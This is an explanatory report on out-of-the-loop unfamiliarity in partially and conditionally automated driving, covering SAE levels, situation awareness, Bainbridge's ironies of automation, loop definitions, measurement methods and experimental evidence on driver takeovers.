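# Out-of-the-loop unfamiliarity in automated driving, and cooperation between driver and car as a remedy

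## Automated cars that still need a driver

Out-of-the-loop unfamiliarity is the lack of current knowledge and motor readiness that sets in when automation has done a person's task for a while. It affects drivers whose cars drive themselves for much of a journey and then hand control back. A driver who has read e-mail for twenty minutes may not know which vehicles are nearby, what the car was about to do or how the steering will feel at this speed, and may have only seconds to find out. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have tried to make the handover easier with better warnings. Some have also proposed that driver and car drive together rather than pass control back and forth.

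### What each level requires of the driver

Engineers and lawmakers usually describe such cars by six levels, each of which specifies how the human and the car divide the work of driving. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines these levels. SAE International, an association of engineers that publishes technical standards, prepared this edition jointly with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO).

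| Level | What the car does | What the human must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Warns, or intervenes for a moment, at most | Drive |
| 1, driver assistance | Steers or controls speed, but not both | Do the rest and supervise |
| 2, partial automation | Steers, accelerates and brakes | Watch the road throughout and step in at once when necessary |
| 3, conditional automation | Drives without supervision under set conditions | Take over when the car signals, or when the vehicle evidently fails |
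| 4, high automation | Drives under set conditions and can bring itself to a safe stop | Nothing while the feature is on |
| 5, full automation | Does the same wherever a human could drive | Nothing while the feature is on |

A feature must give sustained help to rank above Level 0. Automatic emergency braking does not qualify because it acts only for a moment. Old-fashioned cruise control does not qualify either, because it holds a speed without reacting to traffic. The levels apply to individual features rather than whole cars. One vehicle can offer Level 2 assistance on the motorway, a Level 3 feature for traffic jams and Level 4 parking, so the driver's duties can change several times on a single trip.

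At Level 2 the driver does little steering, accelerating or braking, but must watch the road as closely as ever. The car recognises some objects and events and misses others, and the driver has to notice and respond to those it misses. The definition of Level 2 doesn't require the car to give a warning. If the car follows too closely in a bend, for example, the driver must notice and brake.

At Level 3, the driver no longer has to watch the road. SAE International requires the driver only to be "receptive", in the way that a person can notice a fire alarm or a ringing telephone without monitoring it. When the car nears the limits of the conditions it was designed for, it signals the driver and keeps driving for "at least several seconds", a period the standard does not define more exactly. The driver must also respond to failures that anyone in the seat would feel, such as a burst tyre, even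 without a signal. Some Level 3 cars can stop by themselves if nobody responds, but not all can. Every Level 4 car can, and the person in the driver's seat becomes a passenger who may ignore any prompt. Out-of-the-loop drivers are therefore a problem at Levels 2 and 3, and carmakers have put features of both levels on public roads.

These are intended roles, which drivers may not fulfil. SAE International assigns a level based on the manufacturer's design intent, and a driver who neglects to watch the road still has the role of driver. A Level 2 label is therefore no evidence that anybody is watching, and experiments are needed to find out whether people can do what Levels 2 and 3 require of them.

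### Three timescales of driving

A car might be travelling at 108 kilometres per hour on a motorway, with a slow lorry ahead in its lane, another car closing from behind in the next lane, and roadworks beyond the lorry.

The person or system in charge of a car has to act on three timescales at once, which SAE International calls operational, tactical and strategic, after a 1985 paper by J. A. Michon on models of driver behaviour. Operational effort consists of small steering and braking corrections that keep the car in its lane and at a safe distance from the lorry ahead, and these take milliseconds to seconds. Tactical effort covers manoeuvres, such as deciding whether to overtake the lorry before roadworks, checking the mirrors and choosing a speed, and takes seconds to minutes. Strategic effort covers the choice of route, such as whether to leave the motorway to avoid the roadworks, and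 takes minutes to hours.

Partial automation makes the fast corrections, such as those that keep the car in its lane, and leaves most decisions about manoeuvres to the driver. Conditional automation (Level 3) handles both, so the driver chooses only the route. When a Level 3 car hands back control, the driver has to resume both steering and decisions about manoeuvres at once. Steering needs attention within a second or so, but decisions about manoeuvres depend on how the traffic has been developing, which a driver who was reading has not seen.

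### Situation awareness

Psychologists call what this driver lacks situation awareness. Mica Endsley, who developed the idea in the 1980s with military pilots in mind, divides it into perception, comprehension and projection. She calls these levels, but they are unrelated to the SAE levels.

Perception is noticing what is there, such as a lorry, a car in the mirror and warning signs in the distance. Comprehension is understanding what it means. The lorry is much slower than one's own car, the car behind is gaining, and the signs announce roadworks. Endsley uses "projection" to mean predicting what will happen next. For instance, the car behind will be alongside just when the driver must decide whether to overtake the lorry, and once it has passed, there may be no room left to overtake before the roadworks. Someone who looks up from a book perceives the lorry almost at once. Projection takes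 longer, because a single glance shows where the other vehicles are but gives little indication of how fast the gaps are closing.

Several simulator studies suggest that drivers with better situation awareness drive more safely, but the relation is only partially clear, according to a 2025 position paper by De Zwart, Jansen and colleagues. The paper, *When is more actually better*, draws on interviews with five experts. It cites an earlier analysis in which Endsley, one of the co-authors, pooled studies that had tested people with questions about the situation around them. Scores on two such tests correlated with performance at about 0.46 and 0.41, where 1 would be a perfect match. Many of those studies concerned aviation, submarines or process control, so we cannot tell from these figures how strong the link is for driving, or below what level of awareness a driver is unsafe. In Endsley's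 view, good awareness makes a good decision more likely, but a driver with poor awareness may still get through by luck.

The same paper reports that people's ratings of their own situation awareness follow their confidence and do not correlate with their scores on objective tests. A driver who feels ready to take over may therefore be wrong, and has no easy way to tell.

### Takeover requests and time budgets

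A takeover request is the car's signal that the driver must resume control (SAE International prefers "request to intervene"). Some requests are predictable, such as those at the end of the motorway stretch where the feature works. Others come with little notice, and *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* gives sensor failures, collisions, roadworks and extreme weather as examples. Until the request comes, the driver may be busy with a non-driving task, such as writing e-mail or reading a book.

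The time budget is the time between the request and the moment at which the car reaches its limit or the hazard. Some researchers call it the lead time. *Adaptive neuro-fuzzy risk index for safe and interpretable lane-change decisions* approximates it with a simple division:

time budget = (distance to the hazard − minimum safe distance) ÷ speed

Suppose the car on the motorway is travelling at 108 kilometres per hour, or 30 metres per second, and cannot handle roadworks that begin 250 metres ahead. If the car should stay 40 metres clear of them, the driver has 210 ÷ 30 = 7 seconds to take over. Dividing by the car's speed works here because the roadworks stand still. The lorry is moving in the same direction as the car, so one would divide by the difference between their speeds, and the driver would have more time for the same distance.

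Whether seven seconds are enough depends on the takeover time, which researchers define differently. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of the field, notes the confusion and defines it as the time from the request to the driver's first conscious input. This report uses that definition from here on. The paper with the formula uses a longer interval, which includes the driver's first reaction, the return of hands and feet to the controls, and the time until the car runs steadily again. It treats a takeover as feasible only if the time budget covers all three. The two measures can differ considerably. If a driver grabs the wheel after two seconds and the car then weaves for another five, the takeover time is still two seconds.

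*Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) reports an experiment in which the request to take over came when the car was seven seconds from a collision. Instead of e-mail, participants did an n-back memory task, which requires recalling the item from a given number of steps earlier. The researchers combined three versions of the task, each with a different mental demand, with an empty road, 10 vehicles per kilometre and 20 vehicles per kilometre, to separate the effect of mental demand from that of traffic. However, the automated stretch before each request lasted only 30 to 60 seconds, and people may be much better prepared to take over after a minute away from driving than after half an hour.

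### Bainbridge's ironies

The underlying worry is older than automated cars. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described it in chemical plants and other process industries, with examples from aircraft cockpits. She used "irony" to mean a result directly opposite to what one might expect.

Her argument starts with a designer who considers human operators unreliable and tries to remove them from the system. The designer also makes mistakes, which can be a major source of operating problems. The operators still have to do whatever the designer cannot work out how to automate, which leaves them with an arbitrary collection of tasks and little support.

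The operator also loses practice. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level in a few actions, and the output settles smoothly, while a novice makes it swing back and forth around the target. Physical skills deteriorate without use, especially fine timing, so an expert who has only been watching may have become a novice again. They have to act and wait to see what happens, and cannot easily tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from their last correction. Takeovers tend to happen when something is already wrong, which is when the operator needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual.

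People who stop controlling a process lose track of its current state sooner than they lose the skill to control it. Someone controlling a plant keeps a mental picture of its current state, made up more of predictions and decisions than of raw readings, and Bainbridge stressed that this picture takes time to build. Operators of manually controlled plants might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who must act immediately has only minimal information to act on.

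For most of the working day, the operator's remaining task is monitoring. She relied on laboratory studies of vigilance in which even highly motivated people could not maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. She concluded that watching for unlikely faults is "humanly impossible" and that an automatic alarm has to do it. But then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a written log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automation can also hide a developing fault by correcting for it until the trend can no longer be controlled.

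Skill decay is probably milder in drivers than in operators of a plant that runs itself for months, because most drivers still drive by hand on some trips. The half-hour limit may also differ for drivers, since a motorway offers more to look at than a steady dial. But a Level 2 driver has to watch a system that almost always works, which is very nearly the job Bainbridge thought people could not do. Not knowing the current situation seems a worse problem in a car than in a plant, because her operators gave themselves fifteen minutes or more to build a picture of it, while a Level 3 driver has only seconds.

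Level 3 in effect relies on an alarm, since the driver can stop watching until the car signals that they are needed. Bainbridge saw the need for alarms and discussed how training could maintain skills, but she did not think a person could always intervene in time. She wanted a reliable automatic response to failures that unfold within a few seconds. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process.

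The last part of her paper turns to collaboration, in which the human stays involved in decisions and the computer supports them, but she was cautious about this as well. In one study she cited, operators performed worse with computer aid because they made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work. She also warned that people must know which tasks the computer is handling and how, or the same confusion will arise as in a human team without clear responsibilities. Forty years later, designers of automated cars still have to decide whether a better alarm can bring a disengaged driver back in time, or whether driver and car should divide the work differently so that the driver never becomes so disengaged.

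## What it means to be in, on or out of the loop

The term "loop" comes from control engineering. A controller measures something, compares it with a goal, acts to reduce the difference and then measures again. A thermostat does this with room temperature, and a driver does it with the car's position in the lane. If the car drifts left, the driver notices, turns the wheel slightly and sees whether that was enough. When a computer measures and acts instead, the loop still works, but without the driver.

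An early use of "out of the loop" is in a 1972 US patent for controlling air traffic by computer. Its inventor, Willard Meilander of Goodyear Aerospace, wrote that "the controller could be left out of the loop" while the computer directed the aircraft. He did not define the phrase, and he presented leaving the controller out as a capability of the system rather than a danger.

Psychologists soon tested whether people outside the loop would notice a failure, and their first results conflicted. A review by MITRE, a US research organisation, describes experiments from 1977 in which Ephrath and Curry seemed to find that people who watched an autopilot detected failures better than people who flew by hand. Differences in workload did not fully explain the result. In five years of experiments at the University of Illinois, Kessel and Wickens consistently found that people who only watched were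 slower to detect failures. Either result is plausible, because a watcher has more attention to spare, while someone at the controls can feel a change in how the machine responds.

Endsley and Kiris (1995) gave the problem its usual name, the "out-of-the-loop performance problem", after studying people who had to continue a navigation task when an expert system failed. In *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, Kaber and Endsley (1997) applied the idea to automated systems in general. They count anyone who has lost direct, real-time control as out of the loop, including people who supervise a computer, watch for faults, or even just accept or reject the computer's decisions.

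One of their examples is a Boeing 747 that gradually lost power in one engine over the Pacific. The autopilot compensated, so the crew did not notice until the autopilot could no longer do so, and the aircraft fell thousands of feet before they regained control. Slides by SA Technologies, Endsley's company, divide the problem into detecting that a system has failed and understanding what state it is in, and the 747 crew had trouble with both. The concept has since spread well beyond vehicles. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies it to people who supervise software agents.

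### Physical control and monitoring

Driving researchers adopted the phrase but used it in different ways. Some considered drivers out of the loop as soon as they let go of the wheel, and others only when they stopped paying attention to the road. In 2019 Natasha Merat and colleagues, a working group from universities, research institutes and carmakers in Europe, North America and Japan, proposed definitions based on whether the driver physically controls the vehicle and whether the driver monitors the situation.

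A driver is in the loop when "in physical control of the vehicle and monitoring the driving situation", and on the loop when "not in physical control of the vehicle, but monitoring the driving situation". A driver who is not monitoring the driving situation is out of the loop, whether or not they are in physical control of the vehicle.

Merat and colleagues define physical control as a direct link between what drivers sense and how they steer, accelerate and brake. Monitoring is harder to define. It requires drivers to understand how the situation will develop, not just look at the road, and the situation can include what the automation is doing. Monitoring doesn't have to take conscious effort. An experienced driver on a familiar road may monitor the traffic largely out of habit.

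Merat and colleagues also proposed treating the three states as regions on a continuum of engagement. Louw, Markkula, Boer and colleagues (2017) had already based an experiment on that idea in *Coming back into the loop*. They put 75 drivers in a simulator and, before a critical event, altered the screens to vary how much each group could see of the road and of the automation's state. This was meant to take some groups further out of the loop than others. The method gives good control over what drivers can see, but how well they understand it may still vary within each group.

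*DEV* (2025) proposes cars that adjust their automation to the driver and the risk. It expresses engagement as a "driver involvement" index, the proportion of a driver's cognitive, perceptual and physical resources that are available for driving. The index runs from 0, for someone who cannot contribute at all, to 1, for someone who can do the whole task. Drowsiness, distraction, intoxication and unwillingness to take part all lower it. It measures capacity to drive rather than knowledge of the traffic, so someone rested and sober who has just put down a book might score close to 1 without knowing what is in the next lane.

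### What "unfamiliarity" adds

In his lecture slides *Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias*, Christopher Wickens, the psychologist from the Illinois experiments, defines "out-of-the-loop unfamiliarity" as the combined loss of the first two levels of situation awareness, perception and comprehension. When automation does more of the work, people look less at whatever it is handling, so they don't notice when it fails. They also don't understand what it was doing at that moment, so they intervene wrongly, too late or not at all.

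This definition leaves out projection, Endsley's third level. A driver who has looked up and understood the scene has recovered both levels in Wickens's definition, but may still pull out at the wrong time if they cannot yet judge how fast the gaps are closing.

Wickens has not always used the term in the same way. In a NASA talk, *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, Wickens (2021) applied it to people's poor response when automation unexpectedly fails, and added the loss of manual skill as a third cause. It seems better to separate the condition from the response. If unfamiliarity were the poor response itself, it could not explain why the response was poor, and a driver who knew nothing about the traffic but happened to respond well would not count as unfamiliar.

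Being out of the loop also has a physical side in driving. *Getting back into the loop* (Mole, Lappi and colleagues, 2019), a review of research on steering, describes a driver who hands over control at low speed on a dry road, before joining a motorway. While the driver reads e-mail, it rains and the car speeds up. The car then detects roadworks and prompts the driver to take over. A driver who knows about the rain can choose to slow down, but still has to adapt their hand movements because the same turn of the wheel now has a different effect.

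Mole and colleagues call this matching of movements to conditions perceptual-motor calibration. They also discuss how drivers coordinate gaze and steering. To steer smoothly, drivers need to see where the car will be one or two seconds later, because both people and vehicles respond with a delay. In manual driving they therefore look ahead before they steer, and each movement of the wheel changes what they see next. Automation interrupts this cycle. A driver could therefore answer every question about the traffic correctly and still steer badly for a while after taking over.

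In the broader sense, unfamiliarity includes a lack of motor readiness as well as knowledge. This sense is more useful for cars because the driver has to steer almost immediately after taking over.

Merat and colleagues define being in, on or out of the loop by what a driver is doing now, whereas both senses of unfamiliarity depend on what the driver has been doing for the past several minutes. Someone who glances at a phone for a second is briefly out of the loop but has hardly become unfamiliar with anything. Someone who looks up after half an hour of reading may start monitoring at once but remain unfamiliar for some time.

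### Five drivers

Applying the definitions to particular drivers shows where they are hard to use. The entries below for knowledge and motor readiness are expectations based on Wickens's account and the review by Mole and colleagues, not measurements.

| Driver | Position in the loop (Merat and colleagues) | Knowledge of the situation | Motor readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steers by hand while daydreaming | Out, if monitoring has stopped | Patchy | Mostly intact |
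| Supervises hands-free and watches the road | On | Good | Reduced |
| Reads in a Level 3 car | Out | Poor | Reduced |
| Watches the road and feels the car's steering forces | Between on and in | Good | Partly kept |
| Watches a hazard but expects the car to brake | On or out, depending on how one reads "monitoring" | Good about the road, wrong about the car | Reduced if the car has been steering |

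According to Merat and colleagues, drivers who daydream can be out of the loop even while driving manually. *Multimodal interface and reliability displays*, a study of partially automated cars, defines the phenomenon as a temporary disengagement from both the control loop and the monitoring loop, which would exclude anyone who is still steering. The broader definition is useful because experiments usually compare automated driving with manual driving, and manual drivers are not always attentive. But since people can monitor out of habit, it is difficult to say when a daydreaming driver is out of the loop.

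The hands-free supervisor is out of the loop according to Kaber and Endsley, and on the loop according to Merat and colleagues. Kaber and Endsley, much like Bainbridge, think people are bad at monitoring, and would expect the supervisor's attention to lapse. The label "on the loop" is consistent with this because it means that the driver is watching now, not that the driver will still be watching in half an hour.

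Everyone agrees that a driver who is reading in a Level 3 car is out of the loop, as the car's design allows. A driver who has just looked up is harder to classify, because looking is not yet monitoring as Merat and colleagues define it. The driver moves from out of the loop to on the loop at some point in the next few seconds, but the definitions do not specify a threshold.

Steering forces make physical control a matter of degree. Merat and colleagues discuss a car that steers by itself while the driver continuously feels the forces through the wheel, and they consider such a driver still in the loop for steering "to some degree". Walch, Colley and Weber (2019), in *Driving-Task-Related Human-Machine Interaction in Automated Driving*, go further and hold that shared control requires the driver to stay in the loop continuously. Cooperation, in their narrower use of the word, involves the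 driver only for short periods, for instance to make a decision about a manoeuvre. However, a driver could feel every steering correction while reading a message, and would then have some physical control without monitoring the road.

A driver who sees a hazard but misjudges what the automation will do is the hardest to classify. Suppose a driver clearly sees a stopped car ahead and assumes that the automation will brake, but it doesn't. This driver was on the loop if monitoring means watching the road attentively, but out of the loop if it also includes understanding what the automation will do. The stricter definition is closer to what Merat and colleagues wrote, but an observer could apply it only by knowing what the driver expected. The case is plausible, since some participants in test-track experiments hit an obstacle that they had been watching.

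### Conditions that resemble it

Several neighbouring terms describe causes of being out of the loop, or errors that can occur without it.

Drivers are distracted when they attend to something other than what safe driving requires at that moment. A Level 2 driver who reads is distracted, while a Level 3 driver who reads neglects no duty, because the system permits it, but may know just as little about the traffic. Drivers can also lose track of the situation with nothing to distract them, because watching a reliable system is dull.

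Wickens separates complacency from automation bias. Complacent people stop monitoring the process and so miss a failure. People with automation bias do what the automation advises without checking the information behind it. A driver who changes lanes because the display recommends it, without looking in the mirror, shows automation bias even if they have been steering by hand. Both are forms of excessive reliance, a behaviour that, according to Wickens, is often only weakly correlated with the attitude of trust. People may use automation they distrust because they are busy, or do a task themselves because they enjoy it. Asking drivers how far they trust the car is therefore a poor way to find out whether they are watching the road.

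Mode confusion is a mistaken belief about what the automation is doing or who is responsible for what. SA Technologies gives a possible example from the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg, in which the crew may have entered a descent of 3,300 feet per minute when they intended an angle of 3.3 degrees. In a car, a driver who is watching the road with full attention might still think that the steering assistance is on when it has switched itself off. *What driver-related obstacles are involved in self-driving cars?*, by the Dutch road-safety research institute SWOV, lists mode awareness separately from attention, well-calibrated trust and the retention of skills. Mode confusion still overlaps considerably with being out of the loop, because knowing the situation includes knowing what the car is doing, and a driver who has stopped monitoring can easily miss a change of mode.

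Lasting skill loss takes longer to develop. Twenty minutes of reading may leave a driver's steering poorly matched to the current speed and road surface, but the driver still knows how to drive. Someone who has hardly driven for a year may have lost the skill itself, and would then drive worse even after a long look at the traffic. Wickens includes de-skilling in his NASA talk, and Kaber and Endsley list it among the consequences of being out of the loop. It makes sense to treat skill loss separately because the remedy is practice, whereas a better warning or a longer time budget may help an unfamiliar driver.

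### How researchers measure it

No instrument records directly whether somebody is in the loop. Researchers infer it from where people look, what they know and how they respond.

Gaze is convenient because a camera can record it continuously without interrupting the driver. Besides counting glances at the road, researchers can calculate how widely a driver's gaze is spread. Ding, Murzello and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Relationship Between Drivers' Stationary Gaze Entropy and Situation Awareness*, did this in a Level 3 simulator with six areas that a driver might look at. If p₁ to p₆ are the shares of time spent on each area, the usual formula for entropy is

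H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + p₆ log₂ p₆)

A driver who looks at only one area scores 0, and one who divides the time equally among the areas scores about 2.6. With 80 per cent of the time on one area and 4 per cent on each of the others, the score is about 1.2. The score doesn't depend on which area gets the 80 per cent, so a driver who stares at the road can have the same score as one who stares at a screen.

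Ding and colleagues found that drivers with better situation awareness spread their gaze over several areas. But gaze entropy was linearly related to awareness only in the last of three periods, after the driver had perceived the hazard. A system for checking whether the driver is ready would need an earlier indicator.

Looking at something also doesn't guarantee that a driver takes it in. In *Measuring Driver Perception*, Stapel, El Hassnaoui and Happee (2020) recorded thirteen drivers making 91 left turns at complex urban junctions. A minute after each junction, the drivers tried to pick out from a set of pictures the road users they had encountered. Their gaze had come within 2 degrees of 72.8 per cent of the relevant road users, but they recognised only 36.1 per cent. Gaze did not predict which ones they would recognise, and they even recognised 18 per cent of those their gaze had never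 come within 10 degrees of. Some of the gap between looking and recognising must be due to the test, since a driver may notice a cyclist, respond correctly and forget within a minute what the cyclist looked like.

Gaze is also a weak guide to motor readiness. In *Drivers use active gaze to monitor waypoints during automated driving*, Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2021) compared people's eye movements when they steered and when the simulator steered for them, sometimes by replaying their own earlier steering. The overall patterns were very similar, though a detailed analysis found some differences. A driver's eyes may therefore follow the road almost normally even when the driver isn't steering.

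More elaborate models may extract more information from the same recordings. *Model-based estimation of the state of vehicle automation* reports that a statistical model of gaze distinguished drivers who supervised the scene properly from drivers who were out of the loop and whose minds wandered a lot. These two extremes are probably the easiest to tell apart, but a car would also have to classify the drivers in between.

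Freeze-and-ask probes test knowledge more directly. In Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, the experimenter stops the simulation without warning, hides the scene and asks questions about it. A driver might have to say which lane the nearest car is in, whether it is gaining, and where it will be in five seconds. Together, these answers cover all three levels of awareness. Kaber and Endsley used the method with thirty students who had to eliminate coloured boxes before the boxes reached the centre of a screen. They froze the task at three random moments in each awareness trial and tested responses to automation failures in separate trials. Using separate trials avoids interrupting the response, but the awareness score and the response to a failure then come from different occasions.

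Probes measure what people can remember and put into words. They may underestimate a driver who doesn't remember where the car behind was but knows to check the mirror, and they don't measure the feel of the steering. In an alternative, the Situation Present Assessment Method, drivers answer questions while the scene remains visible. *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time* notes that both methods can be intrusive. Questions may draw people's attention to things they would otherwise have ignored, and researchers can't freeze traffic on a real motorway.

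Safety ultimately depends on how well the driver responds. To measure this, researchers give the driver a hazard or a takeover request and record the time to the first input, how steady the steering is, the distance kept from other vehicles and any collisions. In a 2019 review that drew on 53 papers about taking over from automation, Mole and colleagues found that researchers often judged success by reaction time and had paid relatively little attention to what determines steering quality.

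A poor response alone doesn't show what went wrong. The driver may have missed the hazard, misunderstood what the car was doing, or understood both but turned the wheel too far. To attribute the response to automation, researchers need to compare it with how people handle the same hazard when they have been driving manually.

The first failure also matters more than later ones, because people respond worst when they have never seen the automation fail. In one experiment that Wickens described at NASA, participants operated a simulated robotic arm after hours of practice with perfect automation, and the automation failed only on the seventh trial. This design yields one surprising failure per participant, because repeating the failure would only add data about people who have learned to expect it.

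## How automation leaves a driver unfamiliar with the situation

A driver who responds badly when the automation fails may have stopped looking at the road, looked without understanding what was happening, expected the car to deal with the hazard, or lost the feel of the steering. These causes call for different remedies. A warning that gets drivers to look up, for example, does not prepare them for how the steering responds at the car's current speed.

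### Looking at the road less

Steering by hand forces a driver to look ahead. The driver has to check the car's position more often at higher speeds and on roads with more traffic and bends. Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2018) make this point in *The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving*, the paper that defined in, on and out of the loop. When the car steers itself, a driver can usually look away for ten seconds without anything happening.

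In the NASA talk, Wickens presented a simple model of where people look, called SEEV after its four terms:

attention to an area = salience − effort + expectancy + value

Salience is how much the area catches the eye, and effort is how hard it is to move the eyes there. Expectancy is how likely something new is to appear there, and value is how much it matters to the person's task. A door mirror isn't very salient and takes some effort to check, so drivers look at it mainly because they expect other vehicles to appear in it and need to know about them. If the car changes lanes by itself, the driver needs that information less. The model therefore predicts that even conscientious drivers will look less at whatever the automation is handling.

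Carsten, Lai and colleagues (2012), in *Control task substitution in semi-automated driving*, studied what drivers do when the car takes over driving tasks. Participants drove the same 88 kilometres of simulated motorway three times, taking about 45 minutes per drive. On the first drive they did everything themselves. On the second, the car either controlled its speed and following distance or steered, and on the third it did both. The researchers provided DVDs, magazines, puzzles, snacks and an air-guitar game, which participants could use if they wanted.

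Participants did more of these things when the car controlled either steering or speed than when they drove by hand, and more still when it controlled both. How much attention they paid to the road also depended on which of the two the car controlled. Drivers don't seem to experience steering and speed control as equivalent, although analyses of the driving task usually treat them that way. Young and Stanton found in 1997, and again in 2002, that drivers had a much lower workload when the car steered than when it controlled speed and distance.

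The order of the drives makes the result harder to interpret. Carsten and colleagues always put manual driving first because they wanted to study learning and because experience with automation might have changed how people drove manually. But by the third drive, participants had spent an hour and a half on the same calm road, in traffic that never reacted to them, so some might have picked up a magazine even without automation.

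A much larger body of evidence supports only part of the finding. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) pooled 41 studies, with 1,482 participants in total, that compared manual driving with Level 2 automation. With the automation on, drivers looked less at the road and more at other things, by about half a standard deviation. The effect did not differ significantly between simulators and real roads, and there was no sign that researchers had left contrary results unpublished.

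It seems safe to conclude that drivers of partially automated cars look at the road less, but the evidence that they routinely take up other activities is much weaker. Three simulator samples showed a large increase in non-driving tasks, about 0.76 standard deviations, but in seven samples on real roads the increase was only 0.11, which could easily be chance. People may be more willing to watch a DVD in a simulator, where a crash hurts nobody. Vasta and Biondi also found signs of publication bias in the evidence on non-driving tasks.

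Failing vigilance is a separate problem, since attention can lapse while the eyes are still on the road. One might expect supervisors to drift off because they have too little to do, but Vasta and Biondi found no overall difference in mental workload between manual and partially automated driving. An average over a whole drive can hide a change during it, however. Two of the studies in their review lasted an hour and looked for such a change:

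- Zhao and colleagues (2022) tested 58 people. Those with partial automation responded faster to test signals during the first ten minutes than those who drove by hand.
- Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested 48 people and found no overall difference in response times. After 40 minutes, however, the group with automation had become slower, and recordings of their brain activity showed more of the alpha waves that often accompany fatigue.

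Drivers may therefore have spare attention at first and lose it later, roughly when Bainbridge would have expected. Many experiments end too soon to show this. One study in the review found that automation made no difference to how drivers looked ahead for hazards, but its drives lasted only 12 minutes.

### Watching instead of acting

Even a driver who keeps watching the road may understand the situation less well when the car is driving. Kaber and Endsley describe passive information processing, a role in which a person follows what another controller does and accepts or rejects it. The person still scans the same information, but no longer plans, chooses or carries out anything. For example, a driver overtaking a lorry by hand has to judge the gap before pulling out, whereas a driver whose car overtakes by itself can accept the manoeuvre after a glance, without judging the gap.

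People remember an answer better if they produced it themselves, which psychologists call the generation effect. Wickens uses this effect to explain why people lose their understanding of an automated process. He argues that they can't remember what happened if they didn't act themselves.

The Illinois experiments that Wickens and Kessel published between 1979 and 1982 support this idea. Participants either kept a moving system on target by hand or watched an autopilot do it, and had to notice when the system began to respond differently. According to Merat and colleagues, those who only watched were slower to notice the change and recovered less well. In the 1982 experiment, Kessel and Wickens had people switch roles. Those who had first controlled the system by hand monitored it better than those who had only ever monitored, but practice in monitoring did little to help people who then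 took control.

People who had previously controlled the system were still better when they only watched, so the feel of the controls can't explain their advantage. They must have learned something about how the system normally behaves that the people who had monitored it had not.

Endsley and Kiris (1995) looked for the same problem in decisions rather than hand movements. Their participants solved navigation problems at one of five levels of control: deciding alone, receiving advice from an expert system, approving its decisions, being able to veto its decisions, or leaving everything to it. Then the expert system failed and they had to decide for themselves. People who had left everything to the system took longer to decide, and the slowdown was smaller at the intermediate levels.

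Lower situation awareness helps to explain this. Full automation reduced the participants' comprehension but not their perception, so they noticed the facts without working out what those facts meant. Endsley and Kiris concluded that passive processing was a more likely cause than poor vigilance. Their task involved no steering or moving traffic, though, and a slow decision about a route is far less dangerous than one about a lane change.

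In the same laboratory's later experiment with thirty students and coloured boxes, Kaber and Endsley varied how person and computer divided the work of monitoring the boxes, thinking of a strategy, choosing one and carrying it out. Participants dealt with the most boxes when they made the plans themselves and the computer helped to carry them out. Performance fell when person and computer worked out the strategy together. In a fuller account from 1999, awareness generally rose with more automation, the opposite of the 1995 result.

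Endsley has since offered an explanation for the conflict. Automation frees people's attention, which they may use to understand the situation better, but they lose this benefit once another task competes for their attention. This is plausible and fits drivers well, since few people would buy a self-steering car to watch traffic more closely. It also implies that automation can lead to passive processing but doesn't always do so.

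### Expecting the car to act

Drivers may see and understand a hazard but do nothing because they think the car will respond. Victor and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this on a test track. Participants supervised a car that drove itself very reliably behind another vehicle for about 30 minutes. The vehicle ahead then left the lane, revealing a stationary car or a large rubbish bag that the automation did not avoid.

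Twenty-one of the 76 drivers (28 per cent) hit the object while looking at it. Reminders had kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and the researchers had explained the system's limits and the driver's responsibility, but neither measure prevented the crashes.

Pipkorn and colleagues analysed the responses of 76 drivers in such a test in 2021. The only drivers who crashed were those who reported high trust that the car would avoid the object, and some of them never put their hands on the wheel. Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel made no difference to how they responded. The link between trust and crashing is compatible with Wickens's view that trust is often a poor guide to behaviour, because he was talking about a general attitude to automation, whereas these drivers reported what they had expected the car to do about one particular object.

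A test track may exaggerate the problem. Participants knew they were in an experiment, and some may have assumed that nobody would let them get hurt or that the obstacle was part of a demonstration. Still, the experiments are strong evidence against the simple explanation that drivers crash because they aren't looking. In terms of Endsley's three levels, these drivers perceived the hazard but wrongly projected that the car would brake.

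In a similar case from aviation, a Northwest Airlines MD-80 crashed in 1987 while trying to take off from Detroit with its flaps and slats in the wrong position. Only one person on board survived. Kaber and Endsley attribute the crash to the crew's reliance on an automatic warning, which failed to sound. The crew took the silence to mean that everything was in order and did not check the settings by hand. A driver who sees a stopped car ahead might likewise assume that all is well because no alarm has sounded.

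A driver whose car has braked correctly behind other vehicles several hundred times has good reason to expect it to do so again. But the driver can't know from this experience that a stationary car that suddenly comes into view may be much harder for the automation to handle than a slowing one. As the automation improves, drivers see fewer failures from which they could learn this.

### Steering that no longer matches the car

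The review by Mole and colleagues (2019) discussed what happens when road conditions or speed change while the car is driving itself. A little mechanics shows how large the effect can be. For small steering angles and without tyre slip, the sideways acceleration of a car is roughly

sideways acceleration = speed² × angle of the front wheels ÷ wheelbase

where the angle is in radians and the wheelbase is the distance between the front and rear axles. Suppose a driver hands over control at 54 kilometres per hour and takes it back at 108. The speed has doubled, so the same turn of the wheel now pushes the car sideways four times as hard. In most real cars the difference is somewhat smaller because the tyres slip, but a movement that was a gentle correction before may now be a swerve.

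Drivers who speed up by hand adjust without thinking to the gradual change in how the car responds, because they learn from each small correction they make. Automation interrupts these corrections, so drivers face the whole change at once when they take back control.

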